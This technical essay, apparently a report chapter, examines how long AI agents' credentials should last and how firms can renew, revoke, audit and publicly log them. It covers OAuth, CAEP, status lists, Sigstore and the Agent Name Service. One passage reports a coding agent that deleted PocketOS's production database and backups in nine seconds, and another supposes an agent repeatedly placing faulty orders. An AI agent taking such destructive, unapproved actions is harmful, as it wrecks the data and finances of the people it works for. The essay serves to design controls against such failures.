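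Some actions will still need the manager's approval by phone. OpenID Connect, OAuth's companion standard for logins, has a method for this called Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication. At 3 a.m. the request may go unanswered for hours, so the firm has to decide in advance what the agent does in the meantime. For a $2,000 printer, it can wait. If a delay would do harm, the firm should include the action in the original grant, with a limit, or name a second person who can approve it.

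### How often to ask the principal again

A firm can set a fixed end date, ask for reapproval at regular intervals, or require approval for each task. With a fixed end date, the grant simply stops and somebody has to request a new one. With reapproval, the server asks the manager to extend the existing grant. Suppose the purchasing agent places 20 orders on each of 250 working days a year:

| Method | Decisions per year | Longest the agent can continue without a new decision |
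|---|---|---|
| Fixed end date after 30 days | About 12 | 30 days |
| Reapproval every week | 52 | 7 days |
| Approval of every order | 5,000 | One order |

If the manager spends 30 seconds on each order, approving all of them takes about 42 hours a year. At two seconds each it takes less than three hours, but nobody can check an order that quickly. The manager will be tempted to gradually stop checking, and the supplier will receive the same valid approval whether or not the order was checked.

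NIST compares an agent's repeated approval requests to an attack on login systems in which thieves send someone so many requests that the person eventually accepts one. With an agent, ordinary work produces the requests, so no attacker is needed. The comparison is plausible, but it does not show how many requests a person can handle before they stop reviewing them carefully. A firm could test this by occasionally inserting a request that the manager should refuse.

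Renewal is likely to work best when people make fewer, better-informed decisions. For the purchasing agent, a fixed end date after 30 days is reasonable, with individual approval only for purchases above $500. A week before the end date, the manager could receive a list of what the agent bought, the total spent and any orders that suppliers rejected. If the manager does not reply, the grant should end. NIST also mentions "flight plans", sets of actions that a person approves in advance. The agent would then ask again only before doing something outside the plan.

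The request for reapproval also has to reach the manager in time. Watson's draft would have the server tell the app how many seconds of permission remain, so the app can warn the user before its access ends. The draft suggests that the app ask the next time the user is present, or send a message if it works in the background. It also describes a page where users can extend a grant themselves. Extending a grant there should also take some thought, because a single "extend all" button would bring back the one-year grant.

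### When renewal fails

The purchasing agent has only five minutes to recover from a failed renewal. Renewal can fail because the issuer is down, or even when every server is working.

With rotation, if two copies of the agent share a refresh token and renew at the same moment, the server may mistake the slower copy's request for theft. Salesforce warns partners to prepare for this. The same can happen with a single agent if the network fails after the server cancels the old token but before the new one arrives, because the agent will retry with the old token.

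Shopify now lets an app safely repeat a renewal with its old refresh token for up to an hour, according to a developer in the forum discussion *Migrating from non expiring to expiring access tokens*. This prevents many false alarms, but it may give a thief who has the old token an hour to use it without looking suspicious. A few minutes would cover most network faults. Giving each copy of the agent its own refresh token prevents clashes between copies without a grace period.

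Records of expiry dates can also be wrong. ServiceNow, which sells software for managing company IT, stores a refresh token's expiry date when an administrator first authorises a connection. By default, it does not update that date after a renewal. The stored date stays correct if the service issues tokens with a fixed end date. If the service extends the token at each use, the stored date will be too early, and an administrator may think a working connection has expired.

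The response to the Drift theft shows what happens when agents lose access for longer. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September 2025 and restored it on 16 September. The shutdown was a security measure rather than a failed renewal, but it left customers without a chat agent for 11 days. Salesforce had also disconnected Salesloft's other products as a precaution. Several of Salesloft's AI agents kept working with data copied before the disconnection, which became increasingly out of date. Salesloft had to help customers reconcile their Salesloft and Salesforce records before restoring the connection.

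A purchasing agent would face a similar problem if it lost access halfway through an order. It should ask the supplier which orders went through before placing any again.

An operator can often see a failure coming. Useful warning signs include:

- renewals that succeed only after several attempts
- tokens that are older than the renewal schedule allows
- a grant that will end within a week and has no new approval
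- a refresh token that the server unexpectedly rejects

For the second sign, the operator needs to know when each token was last renewed or used. Zendesk, which makes customer-support software, shows administrators a "Last used at" time for each token. If that time is old, the agent may have stopped working or may no longer be needed.

Salesforce notes that a rejected refresh token sometimes means someone has stolen the token. The standard error code is the same whether the token has expired or the server has revoked it. If the agent sends the manager an ordinary request to reconnect, the manager will probably approve it and may never learn about the theft. The request should state when the old token was due to expire, and a rejection before that date should go to whoever handles security.

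## Stopping an agent before its credential expires

Suppose a fault makes the purchasing agent repeatedly order the same $500 printer from several suppliers, and a manager notices when the agent's token has 12 minutes left. Even if the issuer refuses to renew the token, the agent can keep ordering for those 12 minutes. That costs the firm another $6,000 at one order a minute, or $180,000 at one every two seconds. To stop the agent sooner, the firm must contact the suppliers or block the orders before they arrive.

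### Revoking the token at the issuer

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (RFC 7009; Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines the standard way to cancel an OAuth token. The agent's software sends the token to the authorization server and proves its identity. The server checks that the token belongs to that agent, then invalidates it. The standard requires servers to support this for refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens. When a server that supports both revokes a refresh token, it should also cancel every access token under the same grant.

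The standard is mainly for cleanup, such as when somebody uninstalls an app. Only the program that received the token can request its revocation, which is a problem when that program is misbehaving. A manager would normally cancel the grant through the authorization server's own controls. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a way for a security tool to request revocation of all of a user's tokens at once, but it is an individual draft, and its February version was due to expire on 29 August 2026.

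Revoking an agent's token at the authorization server may not stop its orders. A supplier that checks signed tokens itself, without contacting the server, won't know that a token has been revoked. Lodderstedt and colleagues acknowledged that stopping such a token immediately would require a separate channel between the server and the supplier, for which no standard existed in 2013.

### Checking every order with the issuer

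In *introspection*, the supplier sends the token to the authorization server and asks whether it is still active. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015; RFC 7662) defines the method. If the supplier checks every order this way, a revoked token fails at the next order.

Microsoft rejects introspection for its identity service, Entra ID, because checking every call would take too many extra requests. That objection is reasonable given Microsoft's traffic, but it hardly applies to the purchasing agent. At 20 orders a day, the suppliers would send 20 status requests. Renewing 15-minute tokens for 20 suppliers already takes 2,880 requests a day.

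The larger drawback is dependence on the issuer. An agent with a 15-minute token can normally work through a five-minute outage, but if every order needs a status check, orders stop as soon as the issuer goes down. The supplier can reduce this dependence by caching the issuer's answers, but if it keeps them for five minutes, a revoked token may work for another five minutes. Richer suggests that highly sensitive systems turn caching off.

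A supplier that can verify a token's signature might also skip the status request to save time. Hardt and colleagues therefore want issuers to require this request, for example by leaving these tokens unsigned.

### Publishing a list of cancelled tokens

A status list lets a supplier check many tokens with one download. *Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) gives each token a numbered position in a row of bits. The issuer changes the bit when it revokes the token, then compresses, signs and publishes the list. At one bit per token, a list of a million tokens takes 125 kilobytes before compression. With two bits per token, the issuer can also mark a token as suspended, which would suit a firm that wants to pause the agent while it investigates.

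The issuer doesn't learn which token the supplier is checking. If the supplier can't complete the check, it should reject the token. Most browsers, by contrast, accept a certificate whose status they can't confirm.

The delay depends on how often the issuer publishes its list and how long suppliers keep their copy. Suppose both periods are five minutes, and the firm revokes a token just after the issuer publishes a list. A supplier that downloads this list just before the next one appears will rely on it for another five minutes, so it could accept the token for almost ten minutes after the firm revoked it. Looker and colleagues also describe a stricter schedule, in which the supplier counts the five minutes from when the issuer signed the list. This roughly halves the longest delay, but all the suppliers then download the new list at about the same time.

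A list that suppliers refresh every hour would be nearly useless for a 15-minute token. Each renewed token also needs its own position on a list, so a company with 1,000 purchasing agents and 20 suppliers would use 2.88 million positions a day. That is a manageable 360 kilobytes uncompressed, and the issuer can retire a list once all its tokens have expired.

### Sending warnings to suppliers

The issuer can also notify suppliers through the Shared Signals Framework as soon as something changes. According to SGNL (2025), an identity-security company that helped develop the framework, the sender and receiver agree on which events to exchange, about whom, and how to deliver them. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025), known as CAEP, defines the events. It covers "human or robotic users", so it can apply to agents.

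If the firm ended the purchasing agent's session, its authorization server would send a signed message to all 20 suppliers. Each supplier would have to keep a record of the message and refuse the agent's existing tokens until they expired. With 15-minute tokens, it could delete the record after 15 minutes. If a message didn't arrive, that supplier would keep accepting the agent's orders, so the firm would still need tokens to expire as a fallback.

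The firm can send these warnings only to suppliers that have agreed to receive them, and support is still patchy. In *NIST IR 8587 (Initial Public Draft) analysis*, Łaskawiec (2026) asked whether Keycloak, an open-source authorization server, might adopt status lists. A maintainer answered that keeping a full history of tokens would need a lot of storage, and that there were ideas for supporting shared signals.

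| Method | When a cancelled token stops working | Main cost | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth revocation | At the next check with the issuer, or at expiry if the supplier never checks | Little, but often no effect on signed tokens | Published in 2013 |
| Introspection | At the next order, plus any caching time | A request to the issuer for each order | Published in 2015 |
| Status list | When the supplier next downloads the list | Regular downloads and a position for every token | Approved and awaiting publication by the IETF |
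| Shared Signals and CAEP | When the warning arrives | An agreed connection with each supplier | Final since September 2025 |

One qualification to the last row is that the OpenID Foundation is still preparing a profile to help different companies' CAEP products work together. Its *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026) opened a review in July, but in September the working group decided to revise the text and restart the review.

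### Blunter ways to stop an agent

If none of these methods is in place, the firm can disable the agent's account, withdraw the issuer's signing key or block the agent at a gateway. All three can also stop legitimate work.

Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* explains how to disable an agent's account in Entra ID. A disabled agent can no longer log in or obtain tokens, but a supplier that checks tokens by itself will still accept the one the agent already has. For the remaining 12 minutes, disabling the account is no better than refusing renewal. An administrator can also disable the template from which the company created a group of agents. Microsoft calls this a "kill-switch" because it blocks every agent in the group, including those working properly.

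A company-wide policy can block all agents at once. Microsoft warns that this may cause some of its own products to fail, and that features may stop working without explanation to users. It recommends trying the policy in a mode that only reports what it would block. A firm should do this well before an emergency, because it won't have time during one.

Withdrawing the issuer's signing key affects even more, because every token signed with it fails once suppliers stop trusting the key. In a company with 1,000 agents and 20 suppliers, that is at least 20,000 tokens. An issuer built for the usual 33 renewals a second would need ten minutes to replace them. Employees may also have to log in again, unless the company uses a separate key for agents.

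Withdrawing the signing key may also be slow, because suppliers keep copies of the public key. A supplier that refreshes its copy daily could accept the old tokens for most of a day. A routine key change isn't enough either, since issuers usually leave the old key valid until the tokens signed with it have expired. Withdrawing the key makes most sense when a thief has the signing key itself and can create new tokens.

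If all the purchasing agent's orders pass through a gateway, the gateway is the best emergency stop. The firm adds a rule, and the gateway refuses the next order without help from the suppliers. This also works when the supplier is fraudulent and would ignore a revocation. But a thief who has copied a bearer token can send orders directly to an honest supplier, unless the gateway holds the credential that the supplier accepts. The rule must identify the agent precisely, or it may block other agents that use the same connection.

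### Microsoft's longer tokens with faster revocation

Microsoft tried shortening its access tokens' lifetimes and found that this "blunt object" made services less reliable without eliminating the risk. With continuous access evaluation, which is based on CAEP, it then let tokens last up to 28 hours instead of the default one hour. To compensate, Entra ID notifies participating services when, for example, an administrator disables an account or a user changes a password.

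The longer lifetime helps when the issuer fails. An app that renews its token after two-thirds of the token's life could work through an outage of 9 hours 20 minutes with a 28-hour token, compared with 20 minutes with a one-hour token.

ERNW, a security firm, tested how quickly access stopped on four Microsoft services. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026) reports the results on the firm's blog:

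| Change | Microsoft's documented delay | ERNW's measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Account disabled, password changed or refresh tokens revoked | Up to 15 minutes | Mostly 10–40 seconds for SharePoint and Teams; often up to 5 minutes for Exchange |
| User leaves an approved network | None | 0 seconds in every test |
| Entra ID detects a high risk | Up to 15 minutes | Often 2–5 minutes |
| Administrator changes a group's members | Up to a day | Not tested |

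ERNW took only three measurements for each combination of service and event, so these figures are rough. Undoing a mistaken stop can take longer. After an administrator re-enables an account, SharePoint and Teams typically take 15 minutes to recognise it, and Exchange takes 35 to 40.

Coverage is a bigger weakness than speed. ERNW could inspect tokens for 740 Microsoft services and found that only 33 supported Continuous Access Evaluation. Seven of those issued the longer-lasting tokens. Even at a supported service, the app chooses with each request whether to ask for a token that these events can cancel. A thief with a refresh token that isn't bound to a device can therefore ask for an ordinary token, which may work for up to 90 minutes after an administrator revokes the account's refresh tokens. Office 365 IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) considers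 a 28-hour token lifetime reasonable only if applications really support the feature.

Support for software identities is narrower still, covering only requests to Microsoft Graph, the company's general interface to its cloud data, according to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*. There, an administrator can stop an app by disabling or deleting its account. Office 365 IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) describes a command that marks an app as compromised, which also cancels its tokens if they are the right kind. Other companies have no public interface for joining the system, so the purchasing agent's suppliers could not use it.

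Graslie, in *Where Continuous Access Evaluation Stops Being Continuous*, argues that a short token that the issuer can stop only at renewal "is the weaker deal". For a stolen access token, whether this is true depends on how soon somebody notices the theft. By the earlier formula, a thief can use a one-hour token for 40 minutes on average. A 28-hour token that the firm can revoke works until the firm detects the theft and the revocation takes effect. If that takes six minutes in total, the long token is much safer. If it takes six hours, the thief can use the long token for nine times as long as the short one. If nobody notices before the long token expires, the thief can use it for 18 hours 40 minutes on average.

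A firm can combine short-lived tokens with fast revocation. In Entra ID, requiring users to sign in again at set intervals brings the token lifetime back down to 60–90 minutes, and the revocation warnings still work. If an agent's misuse may go unnoticed for hours, fast revocation is safer with short-lived tokens than with long-lived ones.

### Can short lifetimes make revocation unnecessary?

Relying on expiry alone is easiest to justify for stolen access tokens, because a 15-minute token will usually expire before anyone detects the theft.

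This argument is weaker when the agent itself misbehaves. The agent keeps renewing its 15-minute token, so whenever the manager notices the problem, the token will have ten minutes left on average. Even if the problem had gone unnoticed for six hours, a revocation that takes effect in 30 seconds would prevent another nine and a half minutes of orders. That might be one order at the agent's normal pace of 20 a day, but it would be 285 orders, worth $142,500, at a pace of one every two seconds.

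Some agents act too fast for credential expiry or revocation to stop them. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, in nine seconds. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) says the agent had misinterpreted a routine task. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the deletion took a single request and led to a 30-hour outage.

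A five-minute token would not have prevented the PocketOS database deletion. Nor would the 10-to-40-second revocations that ERNW measured, even if somebody had been watching. PocketOS needed a credential that could not delete the database, or a rule requiring a person to approve deletions. The incident is therefore a poor argument for revocation over expiry. Revocation is most useful when harm builds up over several minutes and somebody can notice it in time.

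### When to keep a way to revoke

A firm can decide whether it needs early revocation by estimating the most harm an agent could do during one full token lifetime, within its permissions and spending caps. If the firm can accept that harm, refusing to renew the token is enough. If it can't, it should tighten the limits or keep a way to revoke the token before it expires. If a single action could do unacceptable harm, the firm should require approval or a waiting period before that action, because revocation will probably come too late.

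Whether a firm needs a special way to revoke read-only access before the credential expires depends on the data. An agent that reads a supplier's public price list doesn't need one. Access to customer records carries more risk, because nobody can undo the copying of those records. If the service lets the agent read 100 records a minute, a 15-minute token exposes up to 1,500 records. If that is too many, the firm should first reduce the number the agent can read.

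Reversible changes can still take a long time to reverse. An agent that edits a stock record every two seconds could make 450 wrong changes with one 15-minute token. If the firm can restore the old records with one command, expiry is enough. But if a clerk needs two minutes to correct each record, the repairs would take 15 hours. Revoking the token within 30 seconds of discovering the errors would limit further damage to 15 records, or half an hour's work. Deleting data is reversible only if the agent can't also delete the backups.

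For payments and orders, the spending cap matters most. Without one, an agent could place the $225,000 of orders calculated earlier with a single 15-minute token, so the firm should have a way to revoke it. The $5,000 daily cap would stop a fast agent before most revocations could take effect, so revocation would help mainly against slower mistakes. The firm may never recover a bank transfer, so it should require approval for any transfer larger than it can afford to lose. The payment service should also check the token with the issuer for every transfer, without caching the result.

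In the printer example, the manager should block the agent at the gateway first and then cancel the grant. The agent's token is three minutes old, so the agent will try to renew it in seven minutes. Any supplier that takes orders outside the gateway should check each order with the issuer, and the firm needs to arrange this in advance.

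## Deciding whether short-lived credentials still need a public log

If the purchasing agent's token stops working after 15 minutes, there is little point in recording it in a public log to guard against theft, because it will usually have expired before anyone reads the entry. The short lifetime is a much weaker reason to skip the log when the issuer creates a token it should never have created.

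### Theft and misissuance

If an issuer creates a token at 9:00 and a thief copies it at 9:05, the theft adds no entry to the log, but the token's expiry ends the misuse by 9:15.

A stolen refresh token leaves more of a trace because the issuer creates a new access token each time the thief renews. If the agent normally renews 144 times a day for each supplier, the firm might notice 288 log entries for one supplier. But the issuer can count renewals without publishing them, and refresh token rotation would probably expose the second user sooner.

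Suppose an impostor persuades the issuer that the firm has approved a second purchasing agent for 30 days. The impostor renews every ten minutes and collects 4,320 tokens for each supplier. Every token expires on time, but the impostor can keep ordering for the whole month. The firm never sees the tokens, because the issuer sends them to the impostor. A public log would show the first token under the firm's name on the first day.

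Short lifetimes help a little here if the issuer repeats its checks at each renewal, since the impostor then has to deceive it again. Let's Encrypt lists more frequent validation among the advantages of its 160-hour certificates. Repeated checks don't help against an attacker who controls the issuer, because that attacker can skip them.

| Failure | Effect of a short lifetime | New entry in a public log? |
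|---|---|---|
| A thief copies an access token | Ends the misuse within minutes | No |
| An impostor deceives the issuer | The impostor renews until a check fails | Yes |
| An attacker controls the issuer | The attacker issues another credential | Only if relying parties reject unlogged credentials |

The condition in the last row matters because an attacker who controls the issuer has no reason to log a forged credential that works without a log receipt.

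### DigiNotar: misissuance without a public log

Hackers broke into the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar in 2011, before web certificates had public logs. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues at the security firm Fox-IT, 2012) reconstructed the break-in for the Dutch interior ministry. The dates of 4 and 29 August below come from IBTimes' *DigiNotar Hackers Used 'Advanced Tools' for Intrusion, Report Says*.

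| Date in 2011 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 June | An intruder breaks into DigiNotar's outer network |
| 1 July | The intruder reaches the part of the network that holds the certificate servers |
| 10 July | The intruder issues the first rogue certificate |
| 19 July | DigiNotar detects the breach; it then revokes the rogue certificates it knows about |
| 24 July | The last traces of the intruder end |
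| 4 August | Heavy use of a rogue certificate for google.com begins |
| 28 August | Someone publishes the contents of that certificate |
| 29 August | DigiNotar revokes it |

DigiNotar therefore knew about the breach more than two weeks before the main attack. It missed the google.com certificate and believed by the end of July that it had contained the intrusion. The attackers then used the certificate to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 people, nearly all of them in Iran. That figure is approximate because it is inferred from the 298,140 internet addresses that sent requests about the certificate to DigiNotar's status server.

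The investigators identified 531 rogue certificates but could not be sure they had found them all. DigiNotar generally kept its log files on the same servers that issued the certificates. The intruder had full control of those servers, and somebody had tampered with the files and deleted or altered database records. The investigators also found serial numbers that matched nothing in DigiNotar's official records. Suspicious log entries were only weak evidence of what had happened, and the investigators could not rule out other activity just because the logs didn't show it.

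Six-day certificates might have prevented this attack. If the intruder had lost access by 24 July, a 160-hour certificate would have expired by 31 July, four days before the heavy use began. But an intruder who controls the issuer may be able to set any expiry date, so browsers would have had to reject certificates with longer lifetimes. An intruder who expected the certificates to expire quickly would also have used them sooner.

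A public log could have warned Google at least 11 days before 4 August, but only if browsers had refused certificates without a log receipt. The intruder would then have had to publish the forged certificate before using it.

### The 1.1.1.1 certificates: logged but unnoticed

Logging does not help if nobody notices the entry. Cloudflare runs a public service at the internet address 1.1.1.1 that tells devices where to find websites. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes how Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued 12 certificates for that address without permission between 18 February 2024 and 26 August 2025. All of them appeared in public logs, but nobody reported them publicly until 1 September 2025, more than 18 months after the first was issued.

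Fina said its staff had mistakenly entered the wrong address while testing the issuing process on the live system. iTnews' *Cert authority issued multiple rogue TLS credentials for Cloudflare DNS* quotes a Fina spokesperson as saying that the private keys never left Fina's systems and that Fina destroyed them immediately. Cloudflare couldn't verify this but found no evidence that anyone had used the certificates in an attack.

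Cloudflare was better placed than almost anyone to notice, because it operates public logs and sells customers a service that monitors them. It gives three reasons for its failure:

- Its monitoring system did not send alerts about certificates for IP addresses.
- It had not filtered the alerts well enough, and its staff could not keep up with reviewing them by hand.
- Because there were so many irrelevant alerts, it had not turned them on for all its domains.

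The human response was slow too. After the first public post, Cloudflare received two reports through its vulnerability programme and misclassified both. It declared an incident on 3 September, about 55 hours after the post.

Fina revoked five of the 12 certificates within 33 minutes of their start times. The other seven, each meant to last a year, went unrevoked for nine to 102 days, about 276 days in total. If those seven had lasted 160 hours each, the total would have been about 47 days. Shorter lifetimes would have removed most of the exposure, but Fina could still have repeated the mistake for 18 months.

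Cloudflare also calls the discovery lucky. Browsers require log receipts, but most of the software that uses 1.1.1.1 for lookups does not, so unlogged certificates would have worked there too. Fina happened to log the certificates, but an attacker in control of Fina could have chosen not to.

### Browsers require logging even for six-day certificates

Browser makers have not exempted very short-lived certificates from logging, although the CA/Browser Forum exempted them from compulsory revocation. The *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* applies to every publicly trusted website certificate, whatever its lifetime. A certificate needs embedded receipts from two different logs if it lasts 180 days or less, and from three if it lasts longer. In both cases the receipts must come from at least two operators, so one dishonest operator cannot supply them all.

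A 160-hour certificate therefore needs as many receipts as a 180-day one. Wilson (2025) explains in *Updated Mozilla CT Log Policy* that Mozilla sets the same numbers for Firefox. *Apple's Next CT Policy Update* also requires two receipts at the shorter lifetimes and counts at most one from each log operator.

Let's Encrypt's six-day certificates follow these rules. After issuing the first one, ISRG, the non-profit that runs Let's Encrypt, revoked it to observe its whole life cycle, then pointed readers to the copy in the public logs. That test therefore used expiry, revocation and logging together.

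The different treatment makes sense, because a short enough lifetime can do the work of revocation but not that of a log.

Chrome stops requiring receipts if it has gone 70 days without an updated list of approved logs. Google accepts this gap so that outdated copies of the browser do not reject valid certificates whose receipts come from newer logs. A supplier that checked agents' receipts would also have to choose between skipping the check and risking the rejection of valid credentials whenever its list of logs was out of date.

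### Sigstore: when short expiry creates the need for a record

Sigstore, a free service for signing software, issues certificates that last only ten minutes and logs them all. A signature proves who released the software, so a user can detect a version that an attacker has altered. The user might install the software months after the certificate has expired.

Sigstore's *It’s ten o’clock, do you know where your private keys are?* explains the difficulty. The maker could keep getting new certificates and signing the same release again, but this is tedious. It is enough to prove that the signature already existed while the original certificate was valid. The process works as follows:

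1. The developer logs in through a provider such as Google or GitHub and receives an identity token. An automated program can use a SPIFFE identity document instead.
2. The developer's signing tool creates a new pair of keys and keeps the private key only in memory.
3. The tool sends the public key and the identity token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
4. Fulcio issues a ten-minute certificate that links the key to the developer's identity, and publishes the certificate in a log.
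5. The tool signs the release and uploads the signature and certificate to Rekor, a second public log.
6. Rekor or a separate timestamp service provides a signed statement of the time.
7. When a user later checks the release, the user's software confirms that this time falls within the certificate's ten minutes.

Suppose the certificate is valid from 14:00 to 14:10 on 7 December and the developer signs at 14:03. A user who downloads the release in June can accept the signature even though the certificate has expired, because the timestamp shows 14:03. If someone recovered the private key in January and signed a malicious version, they could not get a genuine timestamp from before the certificate expired.

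The proof is reliable only if the recorded time is. Sigstore acknowledges that the original version of Rekor takes the time from its own clock and does not include it in the tamper-evident part of the log, so its operator could change a recorded time without detection. A separate timestamp authority avoids this by signing the time together with the signature. *Rekor v2 GA* describes a newer log that leaves timestamps entirely to such authorities. Sigstore had planned to make the new log the default, but has since decided to keep the original as the default on its public service for the foreseeable future, to avoid disrupting users. Developers can choose the new log, and recent signing tools can use separate timestamps.

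Fulcio's log is instead meant to reveal certificates that Fulcio should not have issued. Sigstore's *Security model* requires Fulcio to publish every certificate and users' software to reject any that is not in the log. An attacker who takes over a developer's Google account can still get a certificate, but it is useless unless it is in the log, where the developer can see it. The developer has to check the log, however, because Fulcio does not monitor it, and Sigstore warns that misbehaviour may go undetected if nobody else does.

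A certificate that expires in ten minutes could still cause lasting harm, because an attacker needs it only long enough to sign one malicious release, which people might install for years. The effects of an agent's actions can also outlast its credential. In one minute, an agent could sign a three-year supply contract or create an account for somebody else.

The purchasing agent may also need timestamps. Suppose it signs an order at 9:40 with a certificate that expires at 10:00, and the firm claims three months later that a thief signed the order with an old key. If an independent service had timestamped the signature at 9:40, the supplier could show that the order was signed before the certificate expired. The timestamp would not show whether a thief had the key at 9:40. The supplier could keep the timestamp privately with the order, so it would not require a public log.

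### Is it worth finding out too late?

A fair objection is that a log almost never exposes a short-lived credential in time to stop its use. Suppose the issuer mistakenly creates a 15-minute token, the log shows it within a minute, and monitoring software reads the log every five minutes. If a revocation then takes ten minutes to reach the suppliers, as in the earlier calculations, it could take effect 16 minutes after the token was created, a minute after the token expired. That total includes no time for a person to read an alert, and Cloudflare took two days to respond to a public report.

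This objection is correct about the individual token but overlooks the tokens that would follow. If the firm finds the impostor's first token within six minutes and the issuer cancels the grant at once, the impostor keeps access for at most another 15 minutes instead of 30 days. Even if a person reviews the alerts only once a day, a $5,000 daily spending cap would limit the loss to about $10,000, compared with $150,000 over the month.

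When the issuer itself is the problem, relying parties can stop trusting it. IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* reports that software makers stopped trusting all of DigiNotar's certificates, which effectively put it out of business. This protected users from forgeries nobody had found yet, but it also affected legitimate certificates, including those the Dutch government relied on.

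A public log can allow a less drastic response to unauthorised certificates because it helps show how many there are. Nobody could produce a full list of DigiNotar's rogue certificates, so the only safe response was to distrust everything from the affected systems. In the Fina case, Cloudflare searched the logs for all its own names and found no other unauthorised certificates. Microsoft, whose software trusted Fina by default, could then block the specific certificates. It reported doing so about nine hours after Cloudflare contacted it. Cloudflare's search would have missed any certificates that Fina had issued without logging.

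Logs also help settle disputes. The *Incident Report* on Fina's certificates listed them by serial number, linked to public copies, and named the rules they appeared to break. Readers could check the evidence without Fina's cooperation. A firm that finds an agent credential it never approved could show the same kind of evidence to the issuer, a supplier or an insurer.

The evidence for deterrence is weaker. A public log might make an employee of the issuer hesitate to create a false credential that the victim is likely to see, but an outside attacker who expects to finish in ten minutes has less reason to worry about being seen. Fina's staff repeated the same error in public view for 18 months, although people can't be deterred from a mistake they don't know they are making.

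A public log is worth having for short-lived credentials if an attacker could keep getting new ones, or if a single use of one could have lasting effects. It adds little if the firm mainly fears theft of individual access tokens.

### When a private log is enough

Most firms will first consider a private audit log, where the issuer records each credential in a database that outsiders cannot read. A private log costs much less than a public one, keeps the firm's spending limits and suppliers confidential, and can expose many of the same mistakes. If a clerk types $5,000 instead of $500, the firm can find the error by comparing the issuer's records with the manager's approvals.

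A private log is weak because other people have to trust whoever keeps it. Even DigiNotar's own investigators did not trust its logs, because the intruder had been able to alter them. If DigiNotar had immediately copied each entry to a separate system where it could add records but not change them, it would have protected the entries made before the intruder took control. The intruder might still have prevented DigiNotar from recording the forgeries.

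A separate copy also won't satisfy a supplier in a dispute with the firm, because the firm controls both systems. The firm could regularly send the supplier the log's root, so the supplier could detect if any entry was later changed or removed. The root doesn't reveal what the entries contain, so the firm can keep them confidential unless there is a dispute.

| Type of record | Whom it can convince | Whom it fails to convince |
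|---|---|---|
| Log on the issuer's own servers | Staff looking for honest mistakes | Anyone who suspects the issuer or an intruder |
| Copy on a separate system run by the firm | The firm and its own auditors | A supplier in a dispute with the firm |
| Private log with its root sent to outsiders | Outsiders who want proof that nobody changed the entries later | People who need to search for credentials in their own name |
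| Public log, with receipts that relying parties require | Anyone who can read and check the log | Anyone who suspects that the log's operators show different readers different versions |

On the web, a private log kept by one authority is not enough, because any other authority could issue a certificate for the same site. But if the purchasing agent's firm runs the only issuer that the suppliers accept for its agents, the firm has only one issuer to watch, and a private log with a separate copy is a reasonable choice.

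If each of the 20 suppliers instead runs its own authorization server, any of these servers could issue a token in the firm's name, and the firm's private log would not show it. The firm could ask each supplier for a daily list of the tokens it has issued for the firm's agents. This is manageable with 20 suppliers, but a supplier whose server is controlled by an attacker might send an incomplete list. A shared or public log becomes more useful as the number of issuers grows, or when one platform issues credentials for thousands of customers who have no other way to check on it.

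### Public logs of agent identities in 2026

At least one system, the Agent Name Service (ANS), already records AI agents in a log of this kind. It ties each agent to a domain name. Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026) describe the design in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*. They work for organisations including the domain name seller GoDaddy and the network equipment maker Cisco.

The firm could register its purchasing agent as ans://v1.0.0.purchasing.firm.example. A registration authority would check that the firm controls the domain, issue a certificate for that version of the agent, and add the registration to an append-only log. Later entries would record when the certificate is renewed or revoked, or when it expires. Each change to the agent's software requires a new version number and another entry.

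If an impostor tricked the authority into registering an agent under the firm's domain, the firm could find the entry. It would not find a spending limit of $5,000 that should have been $500, because ANS does not record grants. Under the draft, a separate token, like those that OAuth issues, carries a person's authorisation. Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* says, "ANS establishes identity. Applications still decide what a peer may do."

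The log check is also optional. Courtney and colleagues define three levels of verification, and only the highest, Gold, includes the log. If the log is unreachable, the other party checks only the agent's certificate and domain records and notes that it has done so. Like the browsers' soft-fail policy for revocation, this lets an attacker avoid the check by blocking access to the log. An agent can attach its log receipt to its published description so others can verify it without contacting the log. But a supplier would have to require a receipt to get the protection that Chrome gives its users.

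Courtney and colleagues also acknowledge that if one company runs both the registration authority and the log, it could forge entries with no independent check. They propose publishing the log's root on a separate ledger that neither service controls. They also want agents to be able to register with one company and have a different company record the event, but they leave a network of several competing authorities to future work.

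ANS is in use, although its specification is unfinished. GoDaddy says it has built a production registry with a log based on a Merkle tree. According to GoDaddy's *ANS Developer Documentation*, creating a log entry is the last step before an agent becomes active. On 10 November 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts many open-source projects, announced that ANS had joined it with the support of 11 organisations. The project's website still describes the published specifications as drafts under active development. The version by Courtney and colleagues was an independent submission to the IETF, not an agreed standard, and was due to expire on 15 October.

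Several groups are competing to identify agents or help others find them. Domain Brief's *Ein halbes Dutzend Vorschläge will KI-Agenten ins Adressbuch des Internets schreiben* describes proposals from the domain companies Verisign and Identity Digital, and one from a project called Groundmark that needs no central registry. The IETF held a special session in Vienna in July on finding agents, but had not formed a working group by September. CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name* draws attention to the domain industry's commercial interest in the outcome. That interest is a reason to ask whether an agent needs a new domain-based identity when its suppliers already recognise its issuer, though it doesn't make the designs unsound.

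The firm could register its purchasing agent with ANS now to gain experience. Until the suppliers' software rejected agents without a log receipt, though, registration would not stop an impostor from placing orders. The firm would also still need its own record of grants.

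## Deciding what to log and estimating the volume

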